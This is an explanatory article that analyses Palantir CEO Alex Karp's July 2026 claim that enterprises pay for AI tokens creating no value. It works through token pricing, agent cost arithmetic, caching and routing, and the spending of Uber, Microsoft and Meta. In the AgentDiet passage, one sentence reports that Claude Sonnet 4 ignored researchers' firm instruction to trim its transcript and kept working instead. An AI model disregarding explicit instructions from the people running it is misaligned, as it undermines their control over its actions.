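# Alex Karp's July 2026 claim that businesses pay for AI tokens that create no value

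## What did Karp say, and what would make it true?

On 1 July 2026 Alex Karp, the co-founder and chief executive of the American software company Palantir, told the business channel CNBC that large companies were "livid" with the firms selling them artificial intelligence and were paying for "tokens that create no value". He criticized OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the way they charge for their models. He also accused them of overselling the technology and taking their customers' know-how.

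A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that AI models read and write. AI companies bill by the token, usually at a price per million. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models. They sell access to their leading models but keep the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, private. A business can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Businesses increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and rereading their earlier work. An agent doing this uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

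Palantir sells software that connects other companies' models to a customer's data, and it calls the central layer of that software its ontology. It doesn't train frontier models itself. In March, Fortune (2026) described Palantir as the main channel through which the US Department of Defense was using Claude, and in June Fortune (2026) put the company's value at roughly $325 billion. Palantir is therefore both a partner and a competitor of the labs, since all of them want to supply the platform on which businesses and governments run AI. A company dissatisfied with buying tokens directly from a lab is a likely customer for Palantir.

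### The interview of 1 July

Karp was on CNBC's *Squawk Box* to talk about a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. Two days earlier, Nvidia had announced in *Open Models, Closed Environments* that a new Palantir product for US government agencies would use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. The appearance lasted nearly 20 minutes. A machine-made transcript, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), covers only the first seven and a half minutes, but it includes both the "no value" remark and the "livid" passage.

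An anchor asked Karp how the Nvidia deal had come about, and within a minute he was saying that his clients no longer trusted the frontier labs. He called large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, "a critical resource", but said a customer needed an "application layer" such as Palantir's ontology to make them valuable in a factory, a regulated business or a war. He then made the first version of his claim, saying that the "basic view" among American enterprises was that they would waste their time with tokens, get no value, and lose their intellectual property to the labs.

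When an anchor said that this sounded like "shade", Karp replied that it was "reporting". At almost the same moment, he said "I'm profiting from this". The transcript is garbled here and also has him speaking "against my own interest", so it is unclear whether he was admitting a conflict of interest or claiming credit for candour. He made these remarks several minutes before the sentence that made the headlines.

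He then said customers wanted to control their computing, their models, their data and their "alpha", his term, borrowed from finance, for the know-how that gives a business its edge. He asked why the labs charged for tokens instead of taking a share of the gains if their product was so valuable. He then argued that the value came from combining a model, an application layer and computing power, and conceded that this argument was "slightly self-centered".

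After complaining that many companies would not speak in public, Karp said that at "every single enterprise I deal with", "these people are livid". He put their grievance in the first person, saying, "I am paying for tokens that create no value." He went straight on to say that the labs were stealing the alpha of his customers' businesses, that Americans would end up with a wealth tax, and that the labs had "irresponsibly oversold" their models. When the anchor Becky Quick told him he sounded angry, Karp said no, he was channelling "the voice of American business".

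Two articles support the transcript's wording of the "livid" sentence. Higgins (2026) quotes it identically in a Wall Street Journal column, *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*, and Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* has the same passage. A viral post that Tom's Hardware reproduced combines two remarks and misquotes Karp as saying that every enterprise "in this country" is livid. Karp said "every single enterprise in this country" a few sentences earlier, about companies' reluctance to speak publicly, and he attributed the anger to the enterprises he deals with. His earlier remark about the "basic view" was as broad as the viral post, though, so the exaggeration is partly his own. Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*, took "wealth tax" to be Karp's name for high token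 prices, but the transcript suggests he meant an actual tax that "starts with the billionaires" and eventually reaches everyone at the CNBC table.

Only press reports cover the remaining twelve minutes or so. According to PC Gamer's *'Something has gone completely wrong'*, Karp urged the others on the programme to ring a chief executive or two and ask, predicting that the executives would be "twice as livid as me". He also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a "historic figure", as Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* reported, and said he had never seen anything like the company's success.

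In these remarks, Karp did not name a customer or say how much was spent, what return it earned or how many executives he had spoken to. His invitation to call a chief executive was the closest he came to offering a test. His evidence is secondhand, and he gains if people believe it. That doesn't mean the claim is false. Someone who sells software to large companies hears a lot that surveys miss, and executives may tell a supplier in private what they would not tell a reporter. But nobody outside those conversations can check what the executives said, or whether "no value" was their phrase or his summary.

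### How the claim developed

Karp had been attacking the labs' promises for at least ten months. In September 2025 *Palantir CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), a column for the news site Semafor, quoted him as saying that Silicon Valley had "totally effed up" on the promise of AI. By the spring of 2026 Palantir had a more specific target, tokenmaxxing, which is the practice of using as many tokens as possible, or rewarding staff for doing so, as if usage were productivity. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told analysts on an earnings call in May that "more tokens means more slop". In the first week of June Karp compared the habit to a porn addiction, as ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported. He was speaking on TBPN, a talk show that OpenAI had recently bought.

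Karp made his fullest earlier statement in another CNBC interview, with Sara Eisen on 10 June. According to a transcript, *Alex Karp* (2026), he said that in private "every single enterprise we deal with is unhappy" with the labs. Three weeks later, he changed the word to "livid". In June he said the enterprises were unhappy because the labs did not understand large organisations, did not care about them, and wanted them to tokenmax. He also said the discontent "drives our commercial business", a phrase that also appears in a second transcript, *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026* (2026).

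Karp also said in that interview that people inside Palantir debate whether to pay prospective customers to try the labs first, because they "come out of there screaming". If so, the enterprises he deals with are a skewed sample. Some came to Palantir because buying from a lab had gone badly, while companies content with their lab had less reason to call. Most of the labs' customers could therefore be satisfied even if all of Karp's were livid.

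In the other remark, Karp told Eisen he was not denying that large language models were "crucial for the world", but was betting that "the implementation is where the value is", at least for the next seven years. On that view, a token can be worth a great deal once somebody has connected the model to the right data, given it a useful job and put checks around it. Karp left out that condition in July. With it included, his claim is that tokens bought straight from a lab, without software like Palantir's, tend to go to waste. That is more plausible, though it also promotes Palantir's product.

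The day before the July interview, Palantir published a nine-point post on X about "AI sovereignty", meaning an institution's control over its own data and models. As quoted in The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money*, Palantir told institutions that "data retention is your treasure" and that "controlling your weights is controlling your fate". It called tokenmaxxing "the addictive feeling of false progress" and argued that heavy token use rewards throwaway scripts over solid software. The post also contains the pricing argument Karp made on air the next morning, hinting that token sellers have something to hide when they "refuse to charge based on value". The Next Web read the post as a pitch for Palantir's own products but thought the central worry about data and weights was reasonable.

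David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and longtime critic of Anthropic, sided with Karp. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), largely disagreed with Karp in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, granting that many large companies were worried about their returns but calling much of the interview self-serving, inaccurate or contradictory. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had replied directly when Higgins's column appeared ten days later, though an unnamed insider at one of the labs told Higgins that they "would be fools reacting to Karpian theatrics".

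### Four things "no value" could mean

An executive who says "I am paying for tokens that create no value" could be describing any of four situations. Some are worse for the labs than others, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

Two definitions help to keep them apart. The gross value of AI use is what the output is worth to the business before anyone subtracts the cost of producing it. Return on investment, or ROI, is gross value minus cost, divided by cost:

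ROI = (V − C) / C

Here V is the gross value and C is the whole cost, including the token bill and the staff time spent setting up and checking the work. A hypothetical insurer uses a model to draft letters about claims. Each year it pays $1 million for tokens and $0.5 million for the hours its staff spend correcting drafts, so C is $1.5 million.

**The tokens create no gross value.** The staff throw away every draft and write the letters themselves, so V is zero and ROI is −100%. This is the literal meaning of Karp's sentence and the easiest reading to test, because a single well-documented case of useful output refutes it as a universal claim. Kahn points to companies that report value in software development and customer service, but companies have reasons to overstate their projects' success. Better evidence would come from an experiment comparing what similar workers finish with and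 without the tool. The experiment would also have to measure something the business wants. If the model doubles the number of letters but nobody needs the extra ones, they add no gross value.

Karp's narrower claim is that tokens are worthless without the right software around them. To test it, researchers would need to compare the same model's results on the same tasks with and without that software, not just compare using AI with not using it.

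**Some value, but less than the cost.** Suppose the drafts save the insurer $1.2 million of work. V is then positive, but the insurer still loses $0.3 million a year, an ROI of −20%. An angry finance director might well call this getting no value. Kahn concedes to Karp that large companies are not yet seeing enough of a return and are worried about their token bills, and most of that concession fits this case. Testing it requires the full cost of a finished task, including failed attempts and human checking, and the cost of getting the same task done another way. The price per million tokens is of little use by itself for this comparison.

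In the July interview, Karp said that the "true cost" of a frontier model also includes the know-how a business loses to the lab by using it. A company that accepted this could earn a healthy return on its token spending and still consider itself worse off. Kahn found little evidence that such know-how leaks to the labs.

**Value that does not reach profit.** Suppose the drafts now free $3 million worth of staff hours, so ROI is +100% when measured where the work is done. If the insurer keeps the same staff, handles the same number of claims and uses the free hours to answer policyholders sooner, its wage bill and premiums stay the same, and its profit drops by the $1 million it paid for tokens. The hours spent correcting drafts don't reduce profit further because the insurer was already paying those wages. Policyholders get faster answers, at the shareholders' expense. Competition can also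 pass the value to customers, because prices fall when every insurer buys the same tool.

This case is better described as one where the tokens created value and the insurer failed to keep it, even though the accounts alone would suggest they created none. The distinction matters because a firm in this position needs to reorganise its work, whereas a firm whose staff discard every draft needs to stop paying for tokens. Kahn attributes many of the disappointing returns to this sort of failure, in companies that chose unimportant uses or never redesigned their workflows. The relevant evidence is company accounts and surveys of firms, ideally ones that follow adopters and comparable non-adopters for several years, since reorganising takes time. Experiments on individual workers cannot show whether a firm keeps the value, because they measure only the workers' output.

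This reading also makes sense of Albergotti's 2025 remark that one could call business AI useless or transformative and "both statements would be correct". Companies that use the same models at the same prices can get very different results.

**Value that nobody has measured.** The insurer has an invoice for $1 million, but it never recorded how long a letter took before it bought the model, so it can't tell whether V is zero or $5 million. An executive in this position has every reason to be annoyed, and may say "no value" when the accurate statement is "no value that anyone can show me". Surveys and audits can be used to find out whether firms took a baseline before they started and whether they track results now. If most firms do not measure, that would explain much of the anger Karp reports, but it would neither support nor undermine the claim that the tokens are worthless.

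The literal reading of Karp's claim is hard to reconcile with his calling language models a critical resource and selling software that runs on them. He also said in July that clients refuse "to pay the true cost" of the labs' models, apparently meaning that the labs sell below what the models cost to provide. Clients who won't pay more than the current price may still get some value from the models. The second and third readings fit best with his statement that the value lies in implementation. The fourth would be the most awkward for him, because it would mean that the executives he was quoting did not know whether the tokens created value.

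### The average token and the last one

All four readings also leave open whether the claim is about the average token or the last one bought. A company buys tokens for many tasks, some far more useful than others, so the average token can be very valuable even when the last one adds no value.

Suppose a company buys 100 batches of tokens at $1,000 each. It uses 60 for work that suits the model, and each of those produces $3,000 of value. The other 40 produce nothing, because they go to agents that repeat steps without making progress, reports nobody reads, and employees trying to move up an internal usage table. The gross value is $180,000 and the bill is $100,000, so the ROI is 80%, leaving other costs aside. Yet 40% of the spending bought nothing, and a manager who looked only at those 40 batches could repeat Karp's claim and be right. Stopping the waste would cut the bill to $60,000 without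 reducing the gross value, raising the ROI to 200%.

Economists call the value of the last unit its marginal value. Tokenmaxxing is likely to push that value close to zero, because staff who earn credit for usage have a reason to keep using the model after the useful work has run out. Palantir's attack on the practice is therefore strongest as a claim about the last tokens a company buys. Even if those tokens are worthless, the average token may still have value, but a good average does not show that the company is buying the right amount.

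The average and marginal values of tokens also need different evidence. A trial that gives a model to some workers and not others measures something close to the average, because it compares all of the use with none. To measure the marginal value, one has to see what happens when usage changes slightly, and spending limits offer a chance to do that. According to Quartz, Uber and Microsoft have capped or restricted employees' access to expensive AI coding tools after budgets overran. Such a cap shows that the bill was higher than the company wanted, but finding out what the lost tokens were worth would require comparing the work done before and after the cap.

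## How does work become a token bill, and how much of the bill is avoidable?

To stop buying useless tokens, a company first has to identify them, which is hard to do from its invoice. The invoice lists how many tokens each model read and wrote, and at what rates. A failed attempt costs as much as a successful one with the same token counts and rates.

### From a request to an invoice

AI providers charge businesses for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), at a different rate for each. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input includes everything the model reads before answering, such as instructions, attached documents and the earlier conversation. An output token usually costs five times as much as an input token. Output costs more, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*,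 a note for the investment-research firm PitchBook, because a model can read a whole prompt in one parallel pass but needs another pass through the entire model for each token it writes.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google Cloud charges the same rate for this reasoning as for the answer. The cost of the reasoning depends heavily on how much effort the user asks for. The software developer Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, tests new models by asking each one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max".

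Cached input is text that the model processed in a recent request. The provider keeps the result and, if the next request begins with the same text, charges only 2.5% to 10% of the ordinary input price for that text. Storing it costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, which covers five minutes at Anthropic or 30 minutes at OpenAI.

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens at the start of December 2026. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, another OpenAI price page, and the Anthropic, Google Cloud and Willison pages.

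| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 4.00 | 20.00 |
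| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 7.50 |

The most expensive models here cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, although prices for Luna and Haiku are higher for very long prompts. Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic halves its prices for work it can process in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% or 40% off some background requests, depending on how long the customer will wait.

Many businesses only began paying by the token in 2026. Consumers still mostly buy flat-rate subscriptions, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), and companies used to pay a similar flat rate per seat. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved its enterprise customers to usage-based billing in April. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, followed on 1 June, according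 to a blog post, *Token Pricing Squeeze* (2026). GitHub had explained in April that long agent sessions were using far more computing than its plans allowed for.

Willison, a heavy user, estimated in June that his monthly use would cost about $1,000 at Anthropic's metered prices and another $1,000 at OpenAI's. He was paying each company $100, on individual plans that large companies could no longer buy. A company whose employees used as much as he did could see its bill rise tenfold when it moved from such plans to metered prices, without any change in the work. Some of the anger Karp described may therefore be about losing a subsidy, which has no bearing on whether the tokens are useful.

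### Why an agent costs far more than a chat

GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both charge $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a chatbot question with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer costs 0.9 cents.

Now suppose an agent starts a coding task with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and takes 40 steps to finish. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, 500 that the model writes and 1,500 that come back from its tools, such as test results. The model doesn't remember earlier steps by itself, so the agent's software sends it the whole transcript every time. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 98,000 at the last. With n steps, a starting context of C tokens and d tokens added per step, the total is:

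Input = nC + d × n(n − 1)/2 = 40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 780 = 2,360,000 tokens

The model has processed only 98,000 different tokens, but it has processed them 24 times on average. Without caching, the input costs $4.72 and the 20,000 tokens of output cost $0.20. The total is $4.92, almost 550 times the price of the chatbot question. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an 80-step run would cost $16.24, more than three times as much.

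Caching greatly reduces the cost. At Sol's current rates, storing the 98,000 tokens once costs 24.5 cents, rereading the other 2.26 million costs 22.6 cents, and the output still costs 20 cents, for a total of about $0.67. The same run costs about $0.90 on Sonnet 5.5, which charges twice as much for cached input. Both figures assume that each step begins before the stored text expires. If the agent has to wait an hour for someone to approve a change, the business may have to pay to store the whole transcript again.

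Some runs also fail. The cost per completed task is the total token bill for a type of task, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed acceptably. If half of these runs fail, each completed task takes two runs on average and costs $9.84 without caching, $1.34 on Sol with caching, or $1.79 on Sonnet.

Willison's own bill follows the same pattern. On the day in June when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, he spent about $83 on it, $74 of that in a single coding session. The day's use included 57.6 million tokens of cached input and only 0.3 million of output. Rereading the cached input made up about $58 of the $83, even at a 90% discount from the ordinary input price. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the headline input and output prices the same but cut the cached rate from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which would reduce the cost of the same day's use to about $40.

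### How bills rose while prices fell

List prices fell sharply in the second half of 2026. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists Terra's new rates. Three weeks later it cut GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output, according to a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026). GPT-6 Sol then launched at half the reduced price. The price of Anthropic's cheapest current model fell from $1 to $0.10 for input and from $5 to $0.50 for output, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic both priced their new top models 20% below the previous versions. But Google's prices for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon doubled when its introductory rates ended on 1 December.

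Rolfes argued in July that the labs were protecting their expensive models and competing on price only on their cheap ones. He said a price cut of 15% or more to either lab's flagship before the end of August would prove him wrong. OpenAI's promotional cut to Sol met that condition.

Even so, a company that moves its staff from chatbots to agents can easily spend more. With caching, the 40-step run still costs about 75 times as much as the chatbot question, far more than any of these price cuts could offset. Companies were also tempted to pay higher rates for better models. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50 per million tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

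A less visible increase came from Anthropic's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 and used it again in Sonnet 5, which it released the day before Karp's July interview. The company said the new tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Willison ran documents through both versions and counted 42% more tokens for the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 33% more for the Spanish, about 27% more for a file of Python code and only 1% more for Mandarin.

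For Opus customers this was a price rise, because Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.6. Sonnet customers initially did better. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 instead of the usual $3 and $15, so even the English text with 42% more tokens cost about 5% less than before. Once the discount ended, a task that used 30% more tokens would cost 30% more than it had before Sonnet 5, not nearly double as *Token Pricing Squeeze* claimed. The planned return to $3 and $15 also matters less now that Sonnet 5.5 sells for $2 and $10. Anthropic says the new tokenizer helps its models perform better, so some tasks may need fewer attempts, which a document's token count doesn't measure.

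The effective price is what businesses actually pay per million tokens, averaged over the models and discounts they use. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, calculates it from its customers' purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic. It fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). A buyer would have to use about 69% more tokens at the September price to spend as much as in March. By September, the effective price was $0.48 for OpenAI and $0.90 for Anthropic, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

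By late October, the effective price had fallen 48% from its late-February peak, which Ramp now put at $1.22. These figures, from Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*, imply a price of about $0.63. At that price, a buyer would have had to use 92% more tokens than at the peak to spend the same amount. Businesses on Ramp had been increasing their token use fast enough that their spending rose despite falling prices, but in August and September their spending was flat even though they used more tokens.

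The longer trend is steeper. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use on Ramp grew 85-fold and spending 29-fold in under two years, based on data to 15 November. He puts the average token price at 46% of its January 2025 level, but dividing his spending figure by his usage figure gives 34%. Both figures show that the price fell, though the size of the fall is less certain.

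The effective price doesn't measure how much businesses value a token. List prices fell, and some companies switched to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to the labs' frontier models dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and September. But longer agent runs also lower the average, because much of what they read is cached, so a company can have a very low effective price and a very large bill. The 40-step run costs $2.07 per million tokens without caching and $0.28 with it, at the same list prices. Ramp's *AI token cost for businesses* reports that in April, Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, a fifth of the model's list price for input alone.

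Ramp's data also has gaps. Corporate cards miss contracts signed directly with the labs and purchases through cloud marketplaces, which Tunguz says bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. The April page puts the average for all models at $0.72, which is hard to reconcile with the main series, where the average was $1.15 one month earlier. The fall itself is better supported, since a separate index from Silicon Data dropped 54% between late May and October, to just under $1.

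### Where the tokens go inside a run

Studies of agent runs find that most of the tokens are input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that input accounts for most of the cost even with caching. It also found that a small number of runs use far more tokens than the typical run. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), where coding agents worked on robotics tasks, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by more than twenty to one in every setting.

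The proportions differ when several agents share the work. *Tokenomics* (2026) examined ChatDev, a system in which AI agents handle the stages of software development. When ChatDev ran 30 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5, input made up 53.9% of the tokens, output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%. Code review took 59.4% of the total. Shortening the review could save tokens, but the reviewers may have been catching faults that would have made the software unusable. Checking this would require shortening the review and testing the resulting software.

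Other tokens are easier to call waste. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) compared agents' behaviour across programming languages on problems of similar difficulty. Some agents repeatedly hit the same compile error, and some kept revising a solution after it had passed every test. Tokenmaxxing adds another kind of waste that a transcript analysis might not reveal, because the agent could be doing a pointless job efficiently.

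Agents also carry useless text from one step to the next. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) describes AgentDiet, a method in which a language model replaces such text in the transcript with a short note during the run. In one example, a step took up 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 were waste, mostly a long list of tests that had passed. AgentDiet cut the step to 259 tokens. The researchers had first tried giving the agent a tool for erasing its own earlier steps, but Claude Sonnet 4 kept working on the task instead, even when they firmly told it to trim the transcript.

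How much money that saves depends on caching. If the agent in the worked example cut those 1,736 tokens with 35 steps to go, it would avoid rereading about 61,000 tokens. This would save 12 cents at the full input price, but only 0.6 cents at Sol's cached rate. The provider would also have to process and store everything after the cut again. Even if the transcript already contained just two later steps, that would cost about a cent, which is more than the cut saves. Trimming makes more sense when the useless passage is long or the agent has no cache. A study that prices every token at the full input rate will overstate the saving for anyone who already uses caching well.

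Businesses can also spend less by changing the instructions an agent receives or the software around the model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gave coding agents differently worded specifications and found that careful wording cut spending substantially on some tasks. State of AI reports that the cost per task fell 41%, with no loss of quality, when Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, kept the same six models and replaced only the software that organised their work. Writer has a commercial interest in this result, which also fits Palantir's argument that the software around a model matters, but it concerns the cost of the work and not its value. Ramp says its own tool for flagging wasteful AI spending cuts monthly bills by 12%, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*.

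These percentages can't be added together. Caching, trimming and better instructions all save money on many of the same tokens, so a company that has already done one of them saves less by doing another.

### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Businesses can also save by routing, which means sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Published estimates of the savings differ widely, but the potential looks large when one model costs 20 times as much as another.

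*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which compared models on 14 benchmarks, is at the low end of the estimates. An ideal router that always picked the best model would have beaten the best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by only 2.4 percentage points. A router that picked the cheapest model within one point of the best cost just 5% less than the ideal router, because where Sol won, its lead was usually too wide for a cheaper model to qualify.

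A system called AgentRouter, which chooses a model afresh at each step, reportedly did much better, cutting costs by 71.8% while keeping 97.3% of the expensive model's quality. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents' costs, notes that AgentRouter's runs had only 4 to 12 steps and did not involve coding agents. AgentRouter's published description also gives prices for output but not for input, a serious omission because input accounts for most of the cost of running agents.

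Switching models partway through a long run also loses the cache. Sol charges $0.10 per million tokens to reread a transcript it has stored. Terra, nominally half the price, charges $1 to read the same transcript for the first time. Luna charges $0.10 for that first read, the same as Sol charges for a reread. A router can avoid the problem by choosing a model once, before the agent starts. In *Partial Routing* (2026), the router chooses which of two OpenAI models should do a whole coding task, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much.

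A simple method can choose a suitable model before a task starts. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested a table recording which model had done best on each type of coding task. At almost no extra cost, it reached about 83% of the performance of a perfect choice. The remaining gap is still sizeable, and somebody has to deal with the tasks that go to the wrong model.

Rolfes tries to include that cost. If one attempt costs c in tokens and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs a further F in staff time, then:

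Full cost of a finished task = (c + F(1 − p)) / p

Rolfes sets F, the cost of a failed attempt, at $17, for about ten minutes of an employee's time. A finished task costs about $0.67 in tokens with Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.17 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. With staff time included, Opus costs $2.56 and Muse Spark $5.83. These totals rest on Rolfes's assumption that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%. Opus's advantage would disappear if Muse Spark reached 87.6%, so his formula is more useful than his ranking.

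More expensive models don't always perform better. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64% on the main measure of success, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 81% and 77% at less than half the cost.

A model with lower list prices can still cost more to run. Willison reproduces figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for the cost of running its benchmarks on each model at the model's highest effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7,260 and Gemini 4 Argon $2,407, although both then charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra cost $5,324, less than Sonnet, even though its list prices were five times as high. To find out which model is cheaper for its own tasks, a business has to try the models on those tasks and record the failures as well as the tokens.

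### An avoidable token can be part of a valuable task

Suppose the agent in the worked example is fixing a software fault, and the fix is worth $60 to the company. Half the runs fail, and each failure takes up $17 of an employee's time. Without caching, a finished fix costs $26.84 in tokens and staff time, for an ROI of 124%. With caching on Sol, it costs $18.34, and the ROI rises to 227%. It would be fair to call the uncached token bill wasteful, because the company could have avoided 86% of it, but the fix was still worth $60.

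The failed runs are harder to classify. Nobody could use their output, but the company didn't know in advance which runs would fail, and it had to pay for some failures to get the successes. Their cost is therefore part of the price of a finished fix. It becomes avoidable only if the company can find a cheaper model, write a better specification or stop failing runs earlier.

Most of the studies above check whether an agent completed its assigned task, not whether anyone needed the result, so an efficiently written report that nobody reads would count as a success. Their findings support Karp's complaint if it is about how much companies overpay for AI work, but they can't show whether the finished work had any value.

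## Are customers angry, and about what?

Many large companies complained in 2026 about the cost of AI, and several restricted their staff's use of it. Few sounded livid in public. Executives who spoke on the record mostly said that the bills had surprised them or that they couldn't yet connect the spending to results.

### Uber's budget

Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in a few months, largely because its engineers used coding tools like Anthropic's Claude Code so heavily. The company had encouraged them with leaderboards that ranked engineers by how much AI they used. In April its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told the news site The Information that he was "back to the drawing board" because the budget he had expected to need was "blown away already".

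The following month Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, came closer than any other named customer to saying what Karp said. Asked on a podcast about the link between AI use and better products, he replied, "That link is not there yet" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). He said the costs became "harder to justify" if a company couldn't connect them directly to useful features. But he also said that "maybe implicitly" Uber was shipping more. He complained that he couldn't see the value, but he didn't say there was none.

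Uber also introduced spending caps. Several accounts give the limit as $1,500 a month per employee, but Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the limit applies to each coding tool separately. An engineer who uses two tools can spend $36,000 a year, which Willison put at about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. He took this as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber. It is only a hint, because the cap is a maximum and many engineers may spend far less, but Uber would hardly allow so much if it thought the tokens were worthless.

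By late August, Uber's staff were making 9.4 times as many weekly agent requests as in February, but the company's total AI spending had been stable since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). Uber had started routing small tasks to cheaper models, limited each interactive session to 400,000 tokens and shown engineers the running cost of their work. Engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes, so Uber also began keeping cached text for an hour instead of five minutes. The cost per thousand requests on the same model fell by nearly 34% from its April peak.

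Neppalli Naga said that Uber had managed this by treating efficiency as an engineering problem rather than by restricting access, although the caps did restrict it somewhat. Uber no longer resembles a customer that wants its money back, but its spending, while stable since April, is still at about the level that made him rethink his plans. Agents now submit more than 70% of Uber's code changes, but that measures activity, and Macdonald had asked about useful features.

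### Microsoft's licences and Meta's leaderboard

Microsoft's case is harder to interpret because its GitHub Copilot competes with Claude Code. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, summarises a report in The Verge that Microsoft began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moving engineers to a version of Copilot. Six months earlier, it had opened Claude Code to thousands of developers, designers and project managers. Angelo attributes the reversal to how much they used it, and says Microsoft's engineers "had come to rely on" the tool.

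The Verge reported that cost was part of the reason for the cancellations, but Microsoft would have had reason to prefer its own product even if Claude Code had been excellent value. Microsoft also kept the agreement that lets its cloud customers use Claude and commits it to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It did not comment to Fortune on the cancellations.

A Meta employee built an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use across more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down two days after The Information revealed it in April. Meta said the employee had removed it without being asked.

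Estimates of the cost of Meta's tokens vary widely. *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend*, an article in the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, calculates that the 60.2 trillion tokens Meta used in 30 days would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that Meta paid something over $100 million after discounts. Even that could be too high. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, and at that price the total would be about $60 million.

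In June, however, Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that its internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, The Decoder reported. Individual teams had been unable to see or control how much they used. Meta planned to introduce budgets in 2027 and to steer staff away from outside tools such as Anthropic's. Like Microsoft, it has its own models that staff can use instead. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) adds that the company was building a system to track spending in real time and send alerts when it jumped.

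### How staff came to waste tokens on purpose

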